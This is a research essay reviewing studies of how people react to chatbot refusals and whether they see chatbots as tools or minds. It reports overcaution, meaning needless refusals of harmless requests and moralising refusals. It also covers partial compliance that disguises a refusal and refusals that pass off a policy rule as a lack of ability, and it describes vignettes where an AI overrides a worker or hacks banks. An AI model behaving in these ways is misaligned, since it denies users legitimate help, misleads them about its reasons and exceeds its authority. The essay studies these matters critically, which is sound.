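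OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. The rest included requests for light-hearted jokes and ways to cheat in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, and Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly harmful. That is plausible, but these rates don't account for whether the other model also refused. Both models are more likely to refuse a plainly harmful prompt, and a refusal has a fair chance of winning against another refusal. Refusals of flagged prompts also tied more often, at 45% against 38%, which fits this simpler explanation.

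Longer ethical refusals had higher win rates. A fairly long one, one standard deviation above the average length, had a win rate 9 points higher than one of average length. Those that stayed closer to the topic of the prompt also did slightly better. For technical refusals, extra length made no clear difference. People may want a reason or an alternative more when a model declines to help than when it is unable to.

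Some users can respond to a refusal by going elsewhere. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, to estimate how much refusals affect which models people choose. They built a discrete-choice model, a statistical method that infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. It covered whether users make a risky request and which language model they think gives the best response when some may refuse.

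One study found that proprietary models gave better answers and held a larger share of the market than open-source ones, but also refused more. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for people with risky requests. If a regulator made every model follow the same moderation rules, the open-source models would lose that advantage and the market could become more concentrated. This is an estimate from votes on a free test site, where switching models is easy. Someone with a paid subscription and months of saved conversations may put up with more refusals. Even so, complaints of censorship are an incomplete guide to who minds refusals, because they miss users who leave without complaining.

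### Harmless and harmful motives

To test whether people judge a refusal by the reason for the request, *Let Them Down Easy!* gave participants motives to imagine. Each of the 480 participants made two prepared requests to each of four chatbots, one with a harmless motive and one with a harmful motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes could be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or a person looking for jokes that would offend certain groups. For one group of participants, the chatbots fully answered the harmless requests and refused the harmful ones. For the other group, they did the reverse.

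Every participant saw four styles of refusal: a direct refusal, which simply declined; an explained refusal, which gave a reason; a redirection, which declined but offered help with a related, safer topic; and partial compliance. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how many points each style gained or lost compared with a full answer.

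| Style | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.45 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

As in the earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues, people rated bare refusals lowest. They rated redirection no higher than an explanation, and partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal on each of these measures. An explanation can persuade people that a refusal is fair without giving them what they wanted, and it raised ratings for appropriateness and transparency more than for satisfaction.

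Participants' imagined motives made almost no difference to their ratings on average, but they did affect how people judged open refusals. The regression terms in *Let Them Down Easy!*, added up for each group, put a direct refusal of a harmless request about 3.1 points below a full answer on ethical appropriateness, and a direct refusal of a harmful request only about 1.7 points below. For explained refusals, the gaps were about 1.9 and 1.0 points. The motive's average effect is tiny because a harmful motive made refusals seem more appropriate and full answers slightly less so, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The paper describes participants with harmful motives as reacting more negatively to refusals, but by these sums they reacted less negatively to all three styles that openly decline.

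So people do seem to ask whether a refusal suits the person who gets it. This matches what some users told Tang and colleagues. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to what he had told it. Like the tenant, he had an innocent purpose, but the chatbot treated him as a risk.

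There are two reasons not to read too much into the size of these effects. Participants were only pretending to have motives, and the researchers could not check how well they kept up the pretense. The requests were also very mild, because the researchers wanted ones that people could make with innocent motives or bad ones. One of the twenty was "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" A flat refusal of that question would be baffling, so the experiment is better evidence about needless refusals than about refusals of plainly dangerous requests. The tenant's question about the lock falls somewhere between the diet question and a plainly dangerous request.

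### Refusals that people may not notice

Partial compliance did well in the experiment partly because it disguises the refusal. Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance", and they instructed the model that wrote the replies not to mention any limits. Participants could tell that they weren't getting a full answer, since they rated these replies 1.34 points lower on how far the chatbot had complied, but a direct refusal lowered the same rating by 4.18 points. They also rated partial compliance at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons, although they didn't know what the chatbot had decided to leave out.

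This makes partial compliance hard to interpret as evidence of acceptance, because people can't approve of a limit they haven't noticed. If the tenant gets only general remarks about sprung pins, she may decide that the chatbot is vague or doesn't know much about locks. She would then have no refusal to explain, so her beliefs about minds or companies wouldn't affect her reaction. If she works out what happened, she may still feel the dislike that the researchers avoided.

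One user interviewed by Tang and colleagues found that soft refusals, which continue the conversation but steer it elsewhere, felt gentler to newcomers. With experience, she learned to spot the stock phrases in them and came to see them as camouflage that "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". She preferred hard refusals because she at least knew that something she had written had triggered them. This is only one account, but it suggests that experiments that test a single reply overstate the advantage of partial compliance for regular users.

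Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that they rarely used partial compliance, although human participants liked it best of the ways to refuse. One reason may be how chatbots are trained. Training often relies on reward models, which are programs that score possible replies so that a chatbot can learn to produce the high-scoring ones. Reward models often ranked partial compliance below the other ways of refusing.

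Developers have since moved towards partial answers. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method called safe-completions, which it used for GPT-5. Earlier models were mostly trained either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, which works badly for questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The new method instead penalises replies that break the safety rules and otherwise rewards helpful ones, so a model can offer general guidance where it might once have refused. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 should explain its refusals and suggest safe alternatives, which is more open than the partial compliance in the experiment. Users may still find it hard to tell whether an answer is general because of a safety rule.

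### When the chatbot doesn't know

Operators also have to decide what a chatbot should do when it isn't sure of an answer. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. Every refusal in their experiment was epistemic, meaning the chatbot lacked the information to answer, and they left out polarising questions. The results therefore don't cover refusals based on safety rules.

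Each of the 599 participants judged replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and physics. Some replies were true and some were false versions that the researchers had prepared. One group saw only true and false replies, while in the other four groups two or four of the 18 replies were refusals. In two of these four groups, the refusals came with a reason, either that the chatbot couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

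On a five-point scale, participants were on average almost two points less satisfied with refusals than with answers. They preferred even false answers to refusals, though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones. This isn't quite the same as wanting to be misled, since participants learned about the false answers only at the end, and someone who half-doubted an answer might still have thought it worth having. The ratings might have differed if participants had had to act on the answers and live with the results.

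Giving a reason made people more satisfied with refusals, but only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 replies, a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still low on a scale where 1 meant "not at all satisfied". With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference small enough to be chance. Reasons that look like caution at first may start to look like excuses when people hear them repeatedly.

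Participants did not trust a chatbot's answers more when it admitted ignorance on other questions. They rated the answers of refusing systems no more accurate than those of the system that never refused, and thought the refusing systems no more confident in their answers. They took each refusal to be about a single question and did not infer that the system was more selective about what it answered.

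But refusals did little damage to people's view of the whole system. Participants rated each system at the end for qualities such as warmth, competence and trustworthiness, and the five groups gave similar scores. Refusals in conversations about mental health, which are often policy refusals, may also seem less harmful over a longer period. Tang and colleagues showed examples to 53 users and mental health professionals, who rated their effects on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07, just above neutral, for long-term effects. The examples came from news reports and Reddit discussions, where bad experiences are over-represented, so the ratings may be harsher than typical refusals deserve.

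Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for definite answers, which psychologists call the need for cognitive closure, by asking how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain." Participants who scored one standard deviation above average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the systems that refused. Among participants with average or low scores, the ratings did not clearly differ.

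The researchers expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with each refusal, but this group's dislike appeared only when they judged the system as a whole. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among people with a low need for closure. An operator who made a chatbot refuse less to please this group would therefore be giving more wrong answers to the people least able to spot them.

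The same could be true of beliefs about chatbots. Everyone rates a single refusal badly, so people who think of a chatbot as a tool might rate it much as others do, but have a lower opinion than others of a product that refuses. An experiment that asked only about one refusal would then miss the effect of the belief.

I would be cautious about applying the rest of these findings to policy refusals. When a chatbot says that an answer could help someone commit a crime, it raises the possibility that the user is a criminal, which admitting to conflicting information does not. A policy refusal also usually withholds a correct answer, whereas an epistemic refusal may spare the user a wrong one. The tenant may be glad not to get a made-up opening time for a locksmith, but she has less reason to be grateful when the chatbot withholds the instructions.

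The votes in Pasch's study suggest that people mind policy refusals more, which gives operators an incentive to present them as something else. One user in the study by Tang and colleagues liked how Replika, a companion app, handles some sensitive subjects. Instead of refusing outright, it says it is still learning how to talk about the topic. She found this kinder because it didn't blame her. But if the real reason is a rule, this wording presents a policy refusal as a lack of ability and gives the user a wrong idea of why the chatbot stopped.

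### Surprise and lost freedom

Researchers have offered two main explanations of why refusals bother people so much. One is expectation violation, the idea that people react strongly when someone behaves unexpectedly. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon developed the theory to explain interactions between people. As Pasch summarises it, the reaction depends on how unexpected the behaviour is and what it suggests about the other party's intentions. A technical refusal fits what people expect of a machine, but an ethical refusal may both surprise them and suggest that the chatbot has judged them.

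Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney applied the theory to conversational AI in 2021. *Let Them Down Easy!* reports that they found violated expectations affect people's evaluations more than fulfilled ones do. If this holds for refusals, a chatbot that helps nine times and refuses once could lose more goodwill from the refusal than it gained from any one answer.

People's folk theories about what a chatbot is should affect what they expect from it, and so whether a refusal violates their expectations. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed described this. The man who felt he was losing a friend had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend through newspaper articles and people who praised their conversations with it. Another reasoned that "If Google can know a lot, then AI should know everything". A refusal contradicts both expectations, since a friend should be willing to talk and something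 that knows everything should be able to answer. However, both interviewees were describing their expectations in hindsight.

The largest measurement comes from the experiment with 480 participants, in which Zheng and colleagues asked after each reply how far it had matched expectations about "how much and what information should be shared". The answers accounted for about 73% of the variation in satisfaction, 61% in willingness to use the chatbot again, and 37% in judgements of appropriateness. These figures are very large for research of this kind and are probably inflated. Participants rated the match alongside their satisfaction, straight after seeing the reply, and someone annoyed by a reply is unlikely to report that it was what they expected. The researchers did not record what people expected beforehand, so the experiment can't show that expectations caused the reactions.

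The question also combines two kinds of expectation, predicting something and thinking you are owed it. By the tenth refusal, the tenant will predict the next one, so it will no longer surprise her, but she may still think that a chatbot she pays for ought to answer. If refusals upset people because they are surprising, regular users should gradually mind them less, but users who are upset because they think they are owed an answer may never get used to them.

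That second feeling is closer to reactance, the urge to regain a lost freedom. The theory predicts that people will be angry, will want the forbidden thing more, and may try to get it anyway. The tenant, for example, might reword the question until the chatbot answers. Reactance also depends on believing that one was free to have the thing. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a tool should feel that freedom strongly, while someone who thinks of it as a company's service, with the company's rules, might not.

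Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, directly measured reactance to a chatbot's advice, though not to its refusals. They asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something unwise, such as ordering a burger, fries and a coke. The chatbot either bluntly told them not to, politely suggested an alternative, or seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself. Blunt advice produced the most reactance, measured as anger and a sense of threatened freedom. Polite advice produced the least, though participants also found it rather dull.

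Blunt refusals may annoy people for the same reason as blunt advice. But people can ignore unwelcome advice, whereas someone who is refused has to find the answer elsewhere, however polite the refusal is. This may be why a polite explanation in the refusal experiments improved people's ratings but left them well below those for a full answer.

Research is also more divided than the thermostat study suggested on whether reactance increases when a machine seems more like a social being. Cox and colleagues describe two earlier findings that conflict. In research on saving energy and other sustainable behaviour, a more social machine provoked more reactance, especially if it used controlling language. In research on diet, commands provoked more reactance when they came as text than when a robot delivered them with gestures and other non-verbal cues. So it's unclear whether the tenant would resent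 a refusal more if she thought the chatbot had a mind.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Nahar and colleagues measured reactance. Both asked about frustration, and Zheng and colleagues' question came close to reactance by mentioning feeling blocked from reaching a goal. But a person can be frustrated by a locked door without thinking that anyone has taken away a right. Nahar and colleagues did not measure expectation violation either, and Pasch used it to interpret the votes but could not test it.

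An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some participants in advance exactly what the chatbot will refuse, which would remove the surprise but not the restriction. If the warned participants minded the refusal less than the others, that would favour expectation violation. If they were just as angry and kept rewording their requests, that would favour reactance. The researchers would have to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was and what it owed them before giving any warning, because the warning might change those beliefs.

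## Seeing the chatbot as a tool

People who think of a chatbot as a tool have a simple answer to the question of what it owes them: it should do what they ask. Few of them would spell out the reasoning, but it seems to go roughly like this:

1. A tool exists to serve its user's purposes.
2. The person who uses a tool is responsible for what they do with it.
3. A tool has no standing to judge its user.
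4. So if a chatbot refuses a request, either it is faulty or its maker is interfering.

The tenant could apply every step of this argument to her lock. She wants to get into her own flat, she is responsible if she is lying, and a program shouldn't be judging whether she is a burglar. The argument doesn't depend on any technical claim about language models, so learning how they work won't necessarily change her mind. But each premise needs a qualification, and with these qualifications the tool view no longer rules out refusals.

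### Tools with built-in limits

Many ordinary tools restrict what their users can do, and people still think of them as tools. Table saws come with a guard over the blade, cars have child locks, and many colour copiers detect banknote designs and won't reproduce them.

The guard protects the person using the saw, who can usually take it off, and some woodworkers do when it gets in their way. A child lock protects a passenger, and the driver decides whether to turn it on. The copier's limit is the closest of the three to a policy refusal because it protects the public from the copier's user, who can't turn it off. People probably put up with it because hardly anyone has an honest reason to make a convincing banknote, and the limit is narrow and predictable. The tenant's case is different, since plenty of honest people lock themselves out. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether these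 everyday comparisons change anyone's mind about refusals.

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents limit what ChatGPT tells their teenagers about body image, sexuality, dieting and risky activities, according to *Friend or Tool* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025). Someone who sees a chatbot as a tool could welcome these controls as something like a child lock, because the parent is the one directing the tool.

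That suggests people who see a chatbot as a tool care less about whether a limit exists than about who authorised it. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) offers some support for this. Banks interviewed 28 people without expert knowledge of AI and showed them invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, a worker asks for a leisure activity, but the AI disables everything unrelated to work for 48 hours so that the worker will meet a deadline, then refuses to reverse this. Twenty-one people called the behaviour bad. The other seven were undecided, mostly because they didn't know whether the worker had asked for such a restriction or a manager had approved it.

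One participant said of the same conversation that "this is not really a tool" and compared the AI to a baby monitor with a stick. Another pictured AI as a big bag that can hand over what people have put in it but "can't like reach its hands out of the bag". Both objected to a machine taking control of other things. A chatbot that refuses to explain a lock isn't doing that, so the tenant's complaint is weaker than the worker's, even for someone who sees the chatbot strictly as a tool.

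### Who answers for the use

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested the premise about responsibility with short stories about a bank hacking. In one experiment, about 160 people from the UK and the US each read one of three versions. In the first, the user told an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user told it only to make money, and the AI chose hacking. In the third, the AI came up with both the aim and the method. Participants then rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

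| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the aim and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the aim, AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

When the user specifies the harmful act, people put most of the blame on the user, as they should if the chatbot is a tool. The tenant's request is like this because she would be the one opening the lock. But the AI's blame rating of 47 out of 100 is high for a tool, and most people would give a lower rating to a crowbar used in a burglary.

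Another experiment added the AI's developer, who had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at about 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. They evidently didn't treat blame as a fixed amount to divide among the three. Adding the developer also left ratings of the AI largely unchanged, which is odd if people see the AI as its developer's instrument, because blame should then have shifted from the AI to the developer.

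If people will blame a company when its product helps a burglar, the company has a good reason to build in limits such as refusals. A user who would hold the company responsible can't consistently say that only users are responsible for what they do with a chatbot. However, the developer in the story was reckless, and participants might have blamed a careful one much less. Carro and Lagnado also didn't ask whether the AI should have refused.

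Companies sometimes use the same premise to defend themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights compares AI companies to social media companies that say they merely pass along other people's content and aren't to blame for it. It argues that the ability to shape a chatbot's voice undermines this defence. Its example is the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when users complained about the new model's muted tone and OpenAI partly restored the previous model within 24 hours. If a company can change how its chatbot sounds that quickly, it is also responsible for how a refusal sounds.

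### Whether a tool can judge

The claim that a tool has no standing to judge usually rests on the belief that tools lack minds. One researcher, whose paper *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* appeared in 2026, wrote to a colleague that humans have agency, goals and intentions, whereas any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". On this view, a chatbot can no more disapprove of someone than a copier can.

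But if the chatbot is a tool, its refusal reflects a decision by people at the company rather than a judgement of its own, and people are entitled to decide what they will help strangers with. A locksmith who declines to teach lock-picking to someone at the door may be overcautious, but his refusal isn't a malfunction. So the tenant can't use this premise to argue against the company's rule, though she can use it to object to a reply worded as if the program had judged her character and found it lacking.

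With these qualifications, the tool view leads to fairly definite predictions. People who hold it should tolerate a chatbot that cannot do something, because they see a missing function as a limitation of the tool. They should mind more when it could help but refuses, and most when it also lectures them. They should direct their anger at the operator, not the chatbot.

The votes that Pasch analysed fit the prediction about inability, since technical refusals did better than ethical ones, but nobody knows what those voters believed about chatbots. Chen and colleagues' tool video left people more confident of getting what they wanted from a model. This may help explain why a "will not" would annoy someone who sees chatbots as tools, but the study included no refusals.

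The evidence on blame is more direct. In Banks's interviews, 17 of the 28 people talked about humans misusing AI, and one called such a problem "a people problem". When an AI in one of the invented conversations seemed to cheat, a participant traced it to "whoever programmed it". Even people who didn't use chatbots reasoned this way. More experienced users often blamed the person in the conversation for writing a poor prompt. This reaction also treats the chatbot as a tool, but the simple argument leaves it out. A skilled user who gets a refusal may decide that the tenant asked badly, and reword the question.

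People who blame the operator for a refusal already have a low opinion of it. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June 2026, 69% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the companies developing AI tools. A refusal that cites company rules may therefore be no more welcome than one that cites morality, even if it is more honest.

People also don't separate faults from misconduct as neatly as the tool view would suggest. Banks distinguishes functional badness, where a machine is broken or performs poorly, from moral badness, where it violates a norm. In one of the seven conversations, someone asked for help structuring a paper and the AI recommended chaos, on the grounds that logical consistency is a prison. Participants described the AI as broken, hacked or badly trained, as people describe a faulty tool, but they more often described it as arguing, insisting or ignoring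 the user. So even an outright fault can come across as defiance. Across all seven conversations, people counted failing to do what the user asked as one kind of bad behaviour.

### The moral wording of refusals

If lectures are what people with a tool view mind most, it matters how often refusals contain them. Zappavigna used corpus-based discourse analysis to look for recurring patterns in a collection of refusals. The analysis treats language as a set of choices, including how to express approval and disapproval and how to relate to the person addressed. In the refusals, language about right and wrong behaviour runs through the whole reply. The chatbots also turn particular values into fixed symbols by advising users on what is "important" and "not appropriate". A reply like these would tell the tenant what to value when she had asked about pins and springs, and a person with a tool view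 would find that presumptuous.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* measured the pattern across current models. Li and colleagues based their taxonomy on pragmatics, the study of what people do with words in context, and especially on the idea of face, the self-image that a person wants others to respect. A refusal threatens face by rejecting what the person hoped for and limiting what they can do next. People who turn someone down therefore tend to apologise, hedge or give an excuse first, giving up a little of their own dignity to protect some of the other person's.

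The researchers used 200 requests covering 14 categories of harm, 132 from a benchmark of things that models should refuse and 68 from real conversations. They classified each reply by whether it complied, what reason it gave and how it worded the refusal. Two of them coded 100 replies separately and agreed every time on compliance and on the reason. After checking that GPT-5.5 matched the human labels about 95% of the time on compliance and 94% on reasons, they had it code all 3,200 replies. It was less reliable on finer points, such as whether a reply implied that the user should do something better instead.

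The refusals in this sample were mostly blunt. In nine in ten, the model said outright that it would not help. None of the models hedged, and only 3% of refusals gave an explanation before declining. In early 2024, more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models included an apology, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to between 0% and 4%. The apologetic openings that Zappavigna describes are therefore disappearing at these two companies, while the moral language has stayed.

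About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm presented the user's request as wrong, even though disapproval could do damage there. Some expressions of concern were also backhanded. When asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, one model suggested that the user see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues think such replies may provoke people by implying that they are ill.

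Other features of the refusals suit the tool view better. About 55% included an offer to help with something else, and 39% gave some safer information or material. A user who just wants a job done may not care about the moral preamble if something useful follows it. The tenant could read past a sentence about burglary if the chatbot then suggested ringing her landlord.

The tool view conflicts most with the reasons chatbots give for refusing. Li and colleagues separate refusals that cite the system's rules from those that cite ethics, because a rule is imposed on the model, whereas an ethical reason implies that the model endorses the judgement. If a chatbot is a tool, the rule is the accurate explanation, yet the refusals cited ethics more than ten times as often as rules. However, few people would object to hearing that a stabbing is wrong. The models declined 95% of requests about violent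 crime, compared with 47% of requests for specialised advice.

Inconsistency may be as annoying as moralising to someone who wants a dependable tool. In *LLMs and the generation of “moderate speech”*, de Keulenaar (2024) put 250 questions from 165 Reddit forums, in six languages, to eight models of the time. The models tended to refuse or rebut questions that could lead to harm, and their position hardly changed. Their answers to questions that were merely controversial varied between neutral, diplomatic, academic and sympathetic, and a model might not take the same position twice. A user can learn to work around a fixed limit, as people do with a copier, but not one that changes from one attempt to the next.

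None of this shows that people resent moral wording, because neither Zappavigna nor Li and colleagues asked users. Existing experiments suggest the opposite, to some extent. In the experiment by Wester and colleagues, a curt denial did worse than one that expressed an opinion. People apparently prefer a chatbot that expresses some opinion to one that expresses none, though an opinion need not be a reproach.

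Three searches of arXiv found no experiment that varies whether a refusal is written in the first person, how moral its tone is, or whether it cites a rule or the chatbot's own values. A simple experiment could have everyone make the tenant's request and get a refusal of the same length, with the same suggestion to call a locksmith. One group would read that the service doesn't include instructions for opening locks, another that the company's rules forbid them, and a third that the chatbot isn't comfortable helping because someone could get hurt. Participants would first rate how much they see the chatbot as a tool. If the tool view is right, people will react worst to the refusal that mentions discomfort, and the gap will be widest among those who see the chatbot most strongly as a tool. A gap of the same size for everyone would suggest that the wording affects people's reactions regardless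 of how much they see the chatbot as a tool.

### When the tool can act

All of this assumes a chatbot that only answers questions. Agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, fit the tool view poorly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes a classification of AI's roles at work by how much autonomy the system has and how involved the human is. The AI is a tool when both are low, and an assistant when it has high autonomy and the human is barely involved. A chatbot that explains locks to the tenant is near the tool end, and one that finds a locksmith, negotiates the price and lets the locksmith into the building is clearly an assistant. People generally accept that an assistant may decline some orders.

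In Carro and Lagnado's stories, participants also blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose the method itself. In another experiment, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the agentic tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and the user's at 28. So the more a system does by itself, the weaker the claim that its user alone is responsible, and the stronger the case for letting it refuse.

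It is less clear that people's beliefs have followed. The strongest figure comes from a global survey of executives, 76% of whom said they see agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool, according to the BCG Henderson Institute. But executives decide whether to buy such systems and may be repeating vendors' sales language. According to MIT Sloan's account of the same research, just over a third of the companies were already using agents, so many respondents were probably describing something they had not yet worked with.

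Software developers, who do work with agents, are more ambivalent. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) describes them as seeing an agent as both a powerful tool and a possible partner. They valued its breadth of knowledge, but noticed that it didn't learn on the job as even a junior colleague would. Where they knew much more than the agent, they went back to using it as a sophisticated tool, or at best a junior partner. If that holds for refusals, experts may be more likely than beginners to take a refusal as a defect rather than as advice.

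Evidence on the general public is limited. Mathur and Liang (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 US adults, who attributed social intelligence to current agents based on how the agents behave. Respondents were also much happier for such agents to exist for other people than to use one themselves. Anthis and colleagues found an ongoing dispute over whether AI is a passive tool or a humanlike mind. However, they interviewed AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and their newspaper and social media texts end in 2024, before agents were in wide use.

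Ordinary Americans seem reluctant to give agents much freedom. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot* reports that, without human oversight, 57% definitely would not let AI drive their family on the highway, and only 28% would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. This reluctance fits the tool view, since people expect to supervise a powerful machine, but it fits equally well with seeing an agent as a mind they don't trust. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would have to ask the same people what they think an agent is before and after they have used one, and there seems to be no such survey from 2026.

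## Seeing the chatbot as a mind

The tool view predicts fairly clearly what will annoy people about a refusal, but the mind view does not, because it allows two explanations of the same refusal that lead to opposite reactions.

If the tenant thinks the chatbot decided for itself not to help, she could respect the decision as a matter of conscience. She could also resent it, because she assumes the chatbot wondered whether she was a burglar. If she thinks the company stopped the chatbot from helping, she may even feel sorry for it, and she will blame the company for the restriction.

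How much mind a person sees in a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to whether they accept its refusals. As a made-up example, suppose people who see no mind rate a refusal's appropriateness at 4 out of 7. Among people who do see a mind, those who think the chatbot chose to refuse rate it 5, and those who think the company silenced it rate it 3. If these two groups are the same size, their combined average is also 4. A researcher who compared people who see a mind with people who don't would then find no difference, even though seeing a mind had changed the rating of everyone who saw one.

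### Who made the decision

People readily see an agent behind words. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which babies of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box turned, the babies followed its "gaze", as they do with people but not with objects. Expectations also affect whether people see an agent. In a virtual-reality study, participants searched a forest for other beings, though there were none. Those told they had a 95% chance of meeting one reported more beings than those told 5%, and the stated chance made more difference than whether the forest was misty.

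Most refusals give an ethical reason and few cite rules, so they tend to sound like the chatbot's own objection to someone who expects it to have a mind. Very few hint that the company has silenced the chatbot. A user needs other information to conclude that, such as a news report or a memory of the same chatbot answering the same question last month. If that is right, long-standing users should be the most likely to suspect that the company has silenced the chatbot, especially just after an update. A newcomer like the tenant should be more inclined to take the refusal as the chatbot's own.

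### Agency, experience and trust

How people explain a refusal may also depend on what kind of mind they see in the chatbot. The tenant can respect or resent the chatbot's decision only if they think it can make one, so people who attribute more agency to it (the capacity to plan and act) should be more likely to think the refusal was its own. Seeing the chatbot as gagged means seeing it as wronged, so people who attribute more experience to it (the capacity to feel) should be more likely to think the company imposed the refusal.

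This is only a hypothesis, and no study seems to have measured both attributions and then asked people who was behind a refusal. It is also a little too simple, because a mind can be silenced only if it wants to speak, and wanting takes some agency. People are probably most likely to see a chatbot as gagged if it seems to feel a good deal and to have wishes, but seems unable to defy the company.

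*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked 758 people in Malaysia, mostly students aged 18 to 20, to imagine consulting a chatbot about moral dilemmas such as an abortion or a conflict between religion and a personal choice. Respondents who saw more agency in chatbots also tended to rate them higher on morality, the ability to tell right from wrong. With the other qualities in the survey held constant, a rating one standard deviation higher on agency went with a rating about 0.28 standard deviations higher on morality.

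The researchers define agency as having intentions of one's own that go beyond what programmers, manufacturers or owners dictate. Someone who strongly agreed that a chatbot has such intentions could hardly believe that the company had dictated a refusal, so the scale partly measures the belief that the chatbot itself chose to refuse. They deliberately left experience out, and their respondents imagined getting advice rather than being refused it.

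They also report that respondents who found chatbots more likeable thought them more moral, by about 0.21 standard deviations, whether or not they saw agency in them. If a refusal makes a chatbot less likeable, people may also think less of its moral judgement, respect the refusal less, and see it as a snub rather than an act of conscience.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming measured both kinds of attribution and compared them with behaviour. Their 410 US participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The choices came from earlier participants, so they were right about 62% of the time. They contradicted the participant's first answer on 39% of questions, and in those cases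 participants switched 58% of the time.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, such as reasoning and memory, switched to its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as happiness and guilt, switched less often. The two associations were about equally strong in an analysis of individual choices (coefficients of 0.44 and −0.45). People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT were no more willing to take its advice, and if anything took it slightly less (a correlation of −0.10).

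When a chatbot refuses on moral grounds, it asks the user to defer to its judgement, as it does when it gives advice. People who see the chatbot as a good reasoner should find that easier. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming suggest that people may consider an emotional AI volatile or biased, and those who do could blame a refusal on the chatbot's mood. Attributing experience to the chatbot would then make people less accepting of refusals, even if they didn't think it was being silenced. Both reasons would lead to the same low rating, so a study of refusals would have to ask people why they objected.

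The researchers also point out that a chatbot's perceived emotions may matter more when people want personal advice than when they want a fact, such as the population of Colombia. Someone who has told a chatbot about a bereavement may trust its judgement because they think it feels something.

Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported trusting its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. Someone who sees a chatbot as conscious might therefore say they respect its judgement and still keep rewording a request it has refused.

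These are all correlations. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 2,702 US adults, that tested the effects of believing an AI is autonomous or sentient. Participants read about Corion, an invented office assistant. The autonomous version could turn itself on and set its own goals, and the sentient version had sensations and moods. The other versions had both qualities or neither. Everyone also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

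The last and largest experiment had 1,451 participants. The table gives the share of the variation in answers that each quality explained, setting aside the other.

| What participants rated | Autonomy | Sentience |
|---|---|---|
| How much mind Corion has | 11% | 49% |
| Whether AI systems deserve respectful treatment | 2% | 2% |
| Whether fairness applies to AI systems | 1% | 2% |
| Whether AI may harm people | 0.3% | No clear effect |
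| Support for bans on advanced AI | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Across the four experiments, sentience increased moral consideration slightly more than autonomy did, which fits the idea that people feel for a mind that can suffer, but the effects were small. Sentience also made Corion seem more autonomous. If the same happens with chatbots, a person who comes to believe that a chatbot feels will also tend to think that it makes its own decisions, which would blur the distinction between seeing a refusal as conscience and seeing it as a gag.

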